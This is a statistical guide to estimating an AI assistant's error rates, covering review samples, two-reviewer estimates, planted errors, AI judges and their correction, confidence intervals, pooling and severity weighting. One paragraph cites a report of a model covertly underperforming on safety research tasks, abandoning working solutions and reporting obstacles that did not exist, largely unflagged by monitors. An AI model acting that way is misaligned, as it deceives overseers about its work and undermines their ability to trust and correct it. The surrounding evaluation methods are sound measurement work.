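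User reports are still useful because they cost little, arrive quickly and cover every output, including the rare disaster that a small sample would almost certainly miss. They can also contain information that a model does not work out for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash revised answers that contained planted errors. It dealt with the problem in 90.9% of cases when it received a short comment written in the style of a user, and in 81.7% without one.

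Delayed outcomes are later events that reveal an error, such as a supplier querying a payment or a customer asking for a refund that the assistant promised but the policy forbids. They are good evidence that an error mattered. The team should count each error in the quarter when the assistant produced the output. The latest quarter will then look more reliable than it was, because some of its errors have not been discovered yet.

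When an error is discovered late, the team should also check neighbouring work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* warns that errors can accumulate while nobody knows about the first one. In its archived coding sessions, statistical models predicted later errors better when they used the history of earlier ones. If a supplier's query exposes a misread invoice, the team checks the other invoices from the same session. It logs any errors it finds there but keeps them out of its review sample, because it looked where errors were likely.

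### Drawing a review sample

A review sample is the most direct way to find out what users miss. The team uses a random number generator to pick 100 of the quarter's outputs for each task type from the event log, then checks each one against the original document or source. The sample includes outputs that users have already reported, but the reviewers do not know which ones. They see each output as the assistant delivered it, before any corrections.

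The reviewers find the following errors, no more than one in any output.

| Task type | Outputs in the quarter | Errors users reported | Errors in sample of 100 | Implied errors in the quarter | Share that users reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,200 | 12 | 6 | 72 | about a sixth |
| Data extractions | 600 | 9 | 3 | 18 | half |
| Source searches | 300 | 15 | 18 | 54 | just over a quarter |
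| Draft replies | 900 | 6 | 0 | at least 6 | cannot say |

The sample of 100 summaries contained six errors, which implies about 72 in all 1,200, and users reported 12 of them. Summaries had twice as many errors as data extractions in the samples, although user reports suggested that extractions went wrong more often. Users can compare an extracted total with the invoice in seconds, so they report a larger share of extraction errors.

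The sample of draft replies showed no errors, but users had already reported six in the full 900. If those six were the only errors, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about half the time. All four sample figures are uncertain for the same reason, so the team will need confidence intervals before relying on them.

The main weakness of this method is that it often misses rare errors. If one reply in a thousand exposes a customer's bank details, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including such a reply. The other drawback is the time it takes. At an average of six minutes each, 400 outputs take 40 hours to check, and reviewers spend most of that time on outputs with nothing wrong.

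Dropping the outputs that reviewers cannot agree about makes the system look better than it is. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic and compared the results with labels from human coders. The main configuration matched the coders on 69.6% of questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the figure rose to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The invented team keeps disputed outputs in the sample and asks a third person to decide.

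Reviewers also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings that the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ones. If the invented team's reviewers overlook errors, the true error rate for summaries is above 6%, and users reported less than a sixth of the errors.

### Estimating errors from two reviewers

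Two people who check the same outputs separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975.

Suppose the text contains *e* errors. The first reviewer finds a share *p* of them and the second finds a share *q*, so their counts are roughly *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe*. If finding an error is independent for the two reviewers, both will find about *c* = *pqe*. Multiplying *a* by *b* and dividing by *c* leaves *e*:

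total errors ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

The invented team tries this on a separate batch of outputs. One reviewer finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 found by both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 errors. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The overlap also gives each reviewer's detection rate: the first caught 10 of the second's 15 errors, or 67%, and the second caught 10 of the first's 20, or 50%.

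The method assumes that reviewers find errors independently, which is seldom fully true. Some errors are easy for everyone to see and others are hard for everyone, so the reviewers' findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the batch contained another 15 errors that showed only in an annex neither reviewer had opened. The counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 45.

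The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they will find few errors in common. With an overlap of 5 instead of 10, the same counts would give an estimate of 60. Mistaken objections also raise the estimate, because they add to one reviewer's list without adding to the overlap. The two reviewers should therefore save their lists before they talk, then agree which entries are real errors and which ones match before doing the calculation. Even then, when the overlap is small, a slight change in it shifts the estimate considerably. An overlap of 8 would give 37.5 errors and one of 12 would give 25.

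Using two AI models as the reviewers is cheaper, but they tend to catch the same errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones different AI systems caught. Across ten systems, the average correlation between two systems' detections was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relationship. If two such systems each caught 50 of 100 errors, they would have 25 in common if their detections were independent, but about 35 with a correlation of 0.39. The formula would then put the total at about 71 instead of 100.

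Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges shared so many errors that the panel was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure reviewers' detection rate by seeding errors, a method that does not rely on two reviewers being independent. The team takes real outputs known to be correct, introduces one error into each, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. It knows how many errors it planted, so it can count how many the reviewers missed.

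The hypothetical team plants errors in 20 summaries, and its reviewers catch 15, a detection rate of 75%. If they caught the same share of errors in the random sample, the six they found there would mean about eight errors per 100 summaries, or 96 in the quarter. Users would then have reported one error in eight.

This correction is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. A team that plants only glaring mistakes will overestimate the share of real errors its reviewers catch. It should plant the kinds of errors already in its log, in similar proportions, and report a separate detection rate for each kind that it has planted often enough.

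Researchers have planted several kinds of error that would suit tests of office work. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered a number so that it contradicted a table, strengthened a claim beyond the evidence, and reversed a stated conclusion. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* removed crucial information and swapped one name or place for another. It told the model that wrote the errors to explain exactly what it had changed and rate how hard the change would be to spot. An office needs the same kind of list, partly so that it can remove every planted error before anyone uses the output. It must also leave them out of its error rate.

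The team should tell reviewers that it uses seeded errors, but not when, so that the exercise does not feel like a trap. Auditors can also use seeded errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

Seeding errors can also test automatic checkers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of facts taken from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every swap of two rows or columns, which together left 40 wrong cells, and cited page numbers in support of them. Current models are much stronger, but a team can easily repeat the test on the checker it plans to use.

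A checker may miss more real errors than planted ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a model will tend to overlook the kinds of flaw that similar models produce, because whatever led one model to produce the flaw also leads the other to accept it. Ghanem proposes testing this with a ratio, the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. If a checker missed 20% of the planted flaws and 40% of the first model's own, the ratio would be 2, and the test with planted flaws would have shown only half the real miss rate. A ratio of 1 would indicate that the checker's misses are independent of the first model's errors. The team can learn the miss rate on real errors only by having people review a sample.

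### How well automated judges agree with people

An automated judge is a second model that grades the assistant's outputs. It can read all 3,000 of the team's outputs from the quarter, which no reviewer has time to do, but its verdicts are useful for only some questions.

On questions with clear criteria, good AI judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a judge to check whether chatbot responses broke a written rule. The judge agreed with human labellers 86.7% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts. On three kinds of question, kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84, each time within the range for pairs of experts.

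Agreement is weaker where the criteria are vague. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 for two measures of an agent's final answer, but 0.48 for whether its plan for testing the answer was sound. People may have the same difficulty. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators had kappas of 0.85 and 0.89 on two yes-or-no criteria, but 0.20 and 0.29 on two that they rated from 1 to 5. The invented team can reasonably expect a judge to be better at checking whether a total matches the invoice than at deciding whether an omission matters.

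Kappa is lower than percentage agreement for AI judges, as it is for human labellers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the reference labels 85% of the time on one benchmark (kappa 0.51) and 96% on another (kappa 0.84). Verdicts also depend on which judge is used. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which graded agents' use of software tools, pairs of judges agreed on 79% of verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.42, even when they had the correct answer to compare with.

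High agreement with human reviewers may not mean that a judge can find errors. A judge that passed every summary would agree with the invented team's reviewers on 94 of the 100 in the sample, but would find none of the six errors. The team needs to measure both the judge's sensitivity (or detection rate), which is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good outputs it passes.

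*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how well an automatic check detected errors in a real product, an agent that takes food and drink orders. People read the full conversations to find what had gone wrong. In one batch they identified nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing.

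The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the step where the customer confirms the order, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The only other categories in its scoring scheme were customer intent and personalisation, and neither fit better. The scores did not affect whether a conversation passed, because the developers had not connected them to the pass/fail check. A conversation failed only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

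A team can avoid both faults by giving the judge the log's error categories and by tracing a few flags to check that they reach the log. The judge's weakness with errors that span several messages is harder to fix. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test scenarios, a customer asks what is in the basket, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may look polite to a judge that does not check it against the basket's contents.

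Some poor work is hard to recognise even in a full record. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*) describes a model that abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company's monitors mostly did not flag this behaviour.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

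If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true error rate from the share of outputs that the judge flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation of this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

share flagged = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

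Rearranging this gives the error rate:

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the invented team's judge flags 12% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 outputs there would be about 93 errors. The judge would flag about 75 of them and miss 18 or 19. It would also flag about 45 of the 907 good outputs, bringing the total flagged to 120, which is more than the number of errors.

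The team has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on outputs that people have labelled, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration dataset. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which a judge classified pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then used those figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

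When errors are uncommon, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, because most outputs are good and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. If the invented team's judge had a specificity of 0.92 instead of 0.95, the same 12% flag rate would imply an error rate of 5.6%. At 0.98, it would imply 12.8%. The team should therefore label many good outputs as well as faulty ones.

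The correction also needs a judge that is clearly better than guesswork. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires, at minimum, that the judge flag faulty outputs more often than good ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the difference between those two rates is small. With the invented team's judge, flagging one more percentage point of outputs raises the estimate by 1.3 points. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.55 and its specificity 0.60, the correction's denominator would be only 0.15, and the same increase in flags would raise the estimate by nearly 7 points.

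If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true error rate, so Zhang and colleagues could not use it on the batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. The two measured figures also may not hold for material that was not in the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had to assume that its judge performed equally well on a kind of pair that was missing from that set. A team that calibrates its judge on summaries should not apply the result to source searches. The figures can also go out of date, so the team should measure them again after an update to the assistant or the judge.

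The same figures show how many errors would remain if people reviewed everything the judge flagged. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula:

error rate among unreviewed outputs = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors flagged) / (1 − share of outputs flagged)

For the invented team, this is 0.093 × 0.20 / 0.88, or about 2.1%. Even if its reviewers correct every error among the 120 flagged outputs in each 1,000, roughly one in 47 of the other 880 will still be wrong. The team therefore keeps drawing part of its review sample from outputs the judge passed.

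## Working out the error rate for each type of task

The invented team has a count of errors in 100 randomly chosen outputs of each type. A different random sample would probably have given slightly different counts. Before acting on the error rates, the team needs to know how far off each one could be and whether the differences between tasks are larger than chance would produce.

### From the sample to a table of rates

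For each task type, the team divides the number of faulty outputs by the number of outputs it checked. No sampled output contained more than one error, so counting errors instead of faulty outputs would give the same rate.

The denominator should include every sampled output, even those that came back blank or cut off. If failed responses were left out, an assistant that crashed on its hardest requests would look more accurate than it was. Stenstrom and colleagues found that leaving them out changed the ranking of the systems they compared.

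| Task type | Faulty outputs in sample of 100 | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6 | 6% | 2.8–12.5% |
| Data extractions | 3 | 3% | 1.0–8.5% |
| Source searches | 18 | 18% | 11.7–26.7% |
| Draft replies | 0 | 0% | 0–3.7% |

A confidence interval is a range of true error rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. If the team drew many samples and worked out a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that people often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside one particular interval. A Bayesian credible interval has that meaning, but it requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before seeing the sample. If the team assumes that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the two intervals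 have almost the same limits for six errors in 100, so the misreading does little harm here.

The intervals are wide enough to affect earlier conclusions. The quarter's 1,200 summaries probably contained between 33 and 150 errors, of which users reported 12. The share that users reported could therefore be from 8% to 36%, with a best estimate of about 17%.

### The Wilson interval

Most textbooks calculate the interval as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of outputs checked. This is the Wald interval, and it relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. It is unreliable when errors are few. For the 100 draft replies, none of which had errors, it gives 0% ± 0, which would mean that the assistant never makes a mistake. For data extractions it gives a lower limit of −0.3%.

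Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals of this kind for AI benchmarks, many of which have thousands of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept them at that size but object to their use on small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A simple Bayesian interval and one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 both did better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also uses simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong results on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, because its intervals were usually too narrow at these sizes.

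*CogniLoad* (2025), a test of AI reasoning, sets out Wilson's formula:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*)) / *n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. For the summaries, *p* is 0.06 and *n* is 100, and the calculation has three steps:

- The centre is (0.06 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.076.
- The distance to each limit is 1.96 × √((0.0564 + 0.0096) / 100) / 1.0384 = 0.048.
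- The limits are therefore 2.8% and 12.5%.

The centre of the Wilson interval is above the observed 6% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. This keeps the limits between 0 and 100% and gives the interval some width even when the team finds no errors. *LatentMD* (2026), which tested whether language models format text correctly, gives an example in which all 180 outputs fail. The Wald interval for the failure rate is then a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

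A larger sample narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many summaries. If the team checked 400 summaries and found 24 errors, the rate would still be 6% and the interval would be 4.1–8.8%.

### This quarter's outputs or future ones

An error rate can describe either the set of outputs the team sampled from or the assistant's performance on similar work in general. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for benchmarks. The confidence interval is wider for accuracy on the population of similar questions than for accuracy on a fixed set, so two systems may differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the population.

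The distinction between measuring past error rates and predicting future ones matters most for source searches, because the team checked 100 of the 300. If it wants the error rate for those 300, it can multiply the interval's width by √((300 − 100) / (300 − 1)), or about 0.82, since it already knows the results for a third of them, but it needs the full width to predict the error rate for next quarter's searches. The team uses its log mainly to decide how to work in future, so it reports the full intervals.

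### Errors that the reviewers missed

These intervals account for chance in which outputs the team drew, but not for errors the reviewers missed. In the test with planted errors, the reviewers caught 15 of 20, and correcting for that detection rate raised the estimate for summaries from 6% to 8%. But 20 planted errors is a small sample, and the Wilson interval for the detection rate is 53–89%. That range alone would put the corrected error rate anywhere between about 7% and 11%. Even 30 cases leave a wide range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a system finds 88% of 30 positive cases, and the Wilson interval is 72–96%.

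An automated judge can add precision if the team corrects for its errors. Suppose a judge flags 9% of all 1,200 summaries. In the 100 that people also checked, it flags 8 and the reviewers flag 6, so it overstates the rate by two percentage points. Subtracting those two points from 9% gives an estimate of 7%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, the method that Arawjo's software uses. Arawjo calculates that if a judge's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores, using the judge is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. The team would then learn as much from 100 checked summaries and the judge's verdicts as from about 150 checked summaries alone.

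Without the correction, high agreement between judge and reviewers protects less against false findings than it might seem. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference between the things compared. On ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong verdicts, higher agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them.

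### Which differences between tasks are established

The intervals for summaries and source searches overlap slightly, between 11.7% and 12.5%. Arawjo warns that comparing error bars by eye does not settle whether two rates differ. For the rates to be equal, the sample of searches would have to contain unusually many errors by chance and the sample of summaries unusually few, and both happening is less likely than either alone.

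The team should instead calculate an interval for the difference. If it excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. One method, which Robert Newcombe published in 1998, uses the Wilson limits. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *l*₁ is the lower limit for the first and *u*₂ the upper limit for the second:

lower limit of the difference = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) − √((*p*₁ − *l*₁)² + (*u*₂ − *p*₂)²)

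For source searches and summaries, the lower limit is 0.12 − √(0.063² + 0.065²), or about 0.03. The upper limit is calculated the same way, but with the other two Wilson limits and with the square root added instead of subtracted.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Interval allowing for six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source searches and draft replies | 18 | 10.7 to 26.7 | 7.7 to 30.1 |
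| Source searches and data extractions | 15 | 6.7 to 23.9 | 3.5 to 27.3 |
| Source searches and summaries | 12 | 3.0 to 21.2 | −0.4 to 24.7 |
| Summaries and draft replies | 6 | 1.1 to 12.5 | −1.6 to 15.6 |
| Summaries and data extractions | 3 | −3.3 to 9.8 | −6.2 to 12.8 |
| Data extractions and draft replies | 3 | −1.2 to 8.5 | −3.9 to 11.4 |

Four task types make six pairs, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. The last column therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the six comparisons. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when comparisons are closely related, so the column is somewhat conservative.

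Source searches clearly have a higher error rate than data extractions and draft replies. Their rate is very probably higher than that of summaries too, but that difference just fails the strict test. User reports had already pointed to source searches before the team drew its sample, so the team could reasonably have planned only the three comparisons that involve them. With a correction for only three comparisons, the difference from summaries passes, with a lower limit of 0.8 points.

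The sample does not establish any ranking among the other three tasks. The difference between summaries and draft replies is statistically significant on its own, but not after the team corrects for comparing six pairs. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian calculation of the probability that one rate is higher than another. If all rates are assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the probability that summaries are more error-prone than data extractions is about 83%. That is too weak to report as a finding, but it is a reasonable basis for deciding which outputs to check next.

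Researchers with more resources face the same limits. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) reports how often an AI agent completed tasks in five business settings, with about 100 tasks in each. The agent succeeded 64% of the time in retail and 46% in consulting services. The paper's standard errors, which measure the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, imply a 95% interval for that difference of about 8 to 29 percentage points. The evidence for a difference between booking and consulting was weaker. The agent succeeded 53% of the time in booking, and chance could explain the gap.

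For this reason, Stenstrom and colleagues sort systems into groups instead of ranking them, but two of the four divisions between their five groups were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The invented team puts source searches in a high-error group and marks the other three types of task as not yet distinguishable.

### When the sample contains no errors

The reviewers found no errors in 100 draft replies. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all error-free is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the highest rate that would produce an error-free sample 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

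This is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. For 100 replies with no errors, it gives a limit of about 3%. The table's limit of 3.7% is higher mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 replies without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05 and 0.99^298 is just over it. The team should choose the sample size before it starts. If it planned to check 299 replies and found an error in one, it could not replace that reply with another. To allow for one error, it would have to plan a sample of 473. To claim that fewer than one reply in 1,000 has an error, it would need 2,995 replies without one, more than three times the number the assistant drafted in the quarter.

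Users also reported six errors in the 900 drafts, so the quarter's error rate was at least 0.7% and probably no more than 3.7%. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that appear after a medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to say how common a side effect is. When trials found no cases, it recommends the rule of three instead, even though this can make a rare effect look more common than it is.

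The six reports also make it unlikely that a sample of 299 would contain no errors. If they were the only errors in the 900 drafts, a random 299 would include at least one of them about 91% of the time. The rate might be below 1%, but it is so close to that limit that the team would probably have to check most of the drafts to prove it.

How much a sample with no detected errors shows also depends on how thoroughly it was checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was as well as how many patients it covered. If the reviewers catch three-quarters of errors in draft replies, as they did in summaries, 100 replies with no detected errors support an upper limit of about 4% on the error rate. The team would then need 398 such replies to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

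### Weighting the overall rate by use

Managers often ask for a single error rate for the whole assistant. The sample's overall rate of 6.75% (27 errors in 400 outputs) is the wrong figure to give them, because the team sampled 100 outputs of each type regardless of how often people used the assistant for it. Source searches, for example, make up a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the work.

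The correct figure weights each task's error rate by its share of use:

overall rate = (0.40 × 6%) + (0.20 × 3%) + (0.10 × 18%) + (0.30 × 0%) = 4.8%

That implies about 144 errors in the quarter's 3,000 outputs. Newcombe's method extends to weighted averages and gives an interval of 3.3–7.9% for the overall error rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from summaries, which account for 40% of use, so checking more of them would narrow the interval most.

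The weighted rate is correct only for the mix of work that produced the weights. Take the earlier example, in which source searches rise from 10% to 30% of use, draft replies fall from 30% to 10% and no task becomes less reliable:

| Task type | Error rate | Share of use before | Contribution | Share of use after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6% | 40% | 2.4 | 40% | 2.4 |
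| Data extractions | 3% | 20% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Source searches | 18% | 10% | 1.8 | 30% | 5.4 |
| Draft replies | 0% | 30% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| All | | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 8.4% |

The overall rate goes from 4.8% to 8.4%, so the team always prints the shares of use beside it. The team can compare two quarters fairly by applying the same shares to both.

Checking more outputs does not correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu make this point about benchmarks, where more attempts at the same tasks do not fix the mix. A supplier's claim of 95% accuracy may be true for its own test set, but if that set contained few source searches, the team can learn little from the figure about its own work.

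### Task types with few outputs

If the team starts using the assistant to translate letters and the reviewers find two errors in the first ten, the observed error rate is 20%, but the Wilson interval runs from 5.7% to 51%. A perfect record would be almost as uninformative. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025), the model correctly answered all seven questions of one type about ship movements, but the interval for its accuracy still went down to 64.6%. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

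The team could wait for more translations. If it needs an estimate now, it can use partial pooling, which combines the few results from one task with what is known about others. It starts with a prior, a statement of which error rates are plausible before anyone looks at the translations. A convenient form is the beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which acts like a record of α errors and β good outputs that the team has already seen. The estimate is then:

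estimated rate = (errors + α) / (outputs + α + β)

*DIAG* (2026) uses this formula to score mathematics topics when only a few questions from each have been tried. The paper sets α to the overall rate multiplied by a chosen strength, and β to that strength minus α. The invented team has an overall rate close to 5% and chooses a strength of 40 outputs, which gives Beta(2, 38). For the translations, the estimate is (2 + 2) / (10 + 40), or 8%, with a 95% credible interval of about 2–17%.

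The prior matters less as results accumulate. If errors continued at 20%, the estimate would be 15.7% after 100 translations and 19.4% after 1,000.

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of partial pooling on language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They estimated each topic's accuracy from small samples and compared the estimates with results from the full datasets. On average, partial pooling reduced the mean squared error by 30% compared with treating each topic separately. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, though some contained the true value slightly less often than they should have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also recommends partial pooling for AI tests, particularly when some groups have far more results than others.

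Pooling is misleading when a task with little data really does differ from the others. If source searches had been the new task and the first ten had contained two errors, close to what a rate of 18% would produce, the same formula would have given 8%, less than half the rate in the full sample. The lower error rates on the other tasks would have pulled the estimate down, and the team would have missed that source searches were its least reliable task.

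The estimate also depends on the strength of the prior. A strength of 40 suits tasks with similar error rates, but the team's four rates range from 0 to 18%. The strength estimated from that spread is about 10, although four tasks are too few to settle it. With a strength of 10 and the average still at 5%, the estimate for translations rises from 8% to 12.5%.

Even when pooling helps overall, it makes some estimates worse. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) applied pooling to tests of different versions of web products, and between 85% and 90% of estimates improved. The rest became less accurate, and in an error log the estimates that get worse may be the ones that matter most. The team therefore pools only tasks it has reason to think are alike, and prints the raw count next to the estimate. It would not pool translations of legal contracts with draft replies just because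 both are short documents.

### Errors from the same user or document

Wilson's formula treats 100 outputs as 100 separate pieces of evidence, which overstates the evidence if many of them share a cause of error. Suppose the 100 sampled summaries covered only 20 documents, with five summaries of each, and one badly scanned contract accounted for four of the six errors and a second document for the other two. The team would then have seen six errors but only two difficult documents.

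Miller recommends clustered standard errors for data like this. For each document, the team subtracts the number of errors expected at the average rate from the number it found and squares the result. It then adds up the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of outputs.

At a rate of 6%, each set of five summaries should contain 0.3 errors. The squared differences from 0.3 are 3.7² and 1.7² for the two documents with errors and 0.3² for each of the 18 clean ones, which add up to 18.2. The clustered standard error is √18.2 / 100, or 4.3 percentage points. Treating all the summaries as unrelated would give 2.4 points. The team would expect the larger figure from about 31 unrelated summaries, so 31 is the effective sample size. Using 31 instead of 100 in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 2.8–12.5% to 1.6–20.1%.

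The narrower interval is still right for the quarter's 1,200 summaries, because the team drew its sample from them at random. The team needs the wider one to predict how the assistant will handle next quarter's documents. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors still understated the uncertainty when there were few clusters. A Bayesian model that represented the clusters directly performed better.

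The size of the effect varies by benchmark. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage, it was 10% larger. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, includes the calculation.

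Running the same request several times creates a similar problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct method gave 7.3. More attempts at those 20 tasks would show how consistently the agent handled them, but would show very little about tasks it had not tried. A second assistant may not provide independent evidence either. Pan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model often fail together.

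The team records the user and document for every output and reports how many users and documents the sample covered. If one person's standing request caused ten of the 18 search errors, rewriting that request would be better than warning everyone about source searches. Drawing at most one output per document also reduces clustering, but it gives heavily used documents less weight than their share of the work.

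### Combining frequency and severity

Error rates count a wrong date format and a leaked bank account as one error each. Risk combines how often errors happen with how much harm they do:

risk per output = error rate × average severity of an error

Rabanser and colleagues use a version of this formula for rule violations by AI agents, and trace it to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. They weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

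The hypothetical team gives its own four levels weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points. It doesn't use the labels 1 to 4 as weights because a leak of bank details is far more than four times as bad as an awkward date.

| Task type | Errors in sample, by severity | Average points per error | Risk per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3 | 22 | 0.06 × 22 = 1.3 |
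| Data extractions | 1 at level 2, 2 at level 3 | 70 | 0.03 × 70 = 2.1 |
| Source searches | 4 at level 1, 14 at level 2 | 8 | 0.18 × 8 = 1.4 |
| Draft replies | None found | Unknown | Unknown |

Data extractions have one-sixth the error rate of source searches but a higher estimated risk, because a wrong total can lead to a wrong payment. But the order depends on the weights. If the team had used the labels 1 to 4 as points, source searches would have scored 0.32 and data extractions 0.08. The team should agree on the weights before it sees the results, and print them with the table.

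The risk figures are also less certain than the error rates. The estimate for data extractions comes almost entirely from two level 3 errors. The Wilson interval for two in 100 is 0.6–7.0%, so those errors alone could contribute from 0.6 to 7 points per output. The sample therefore does not establish that data extractions are riskier than source searches.

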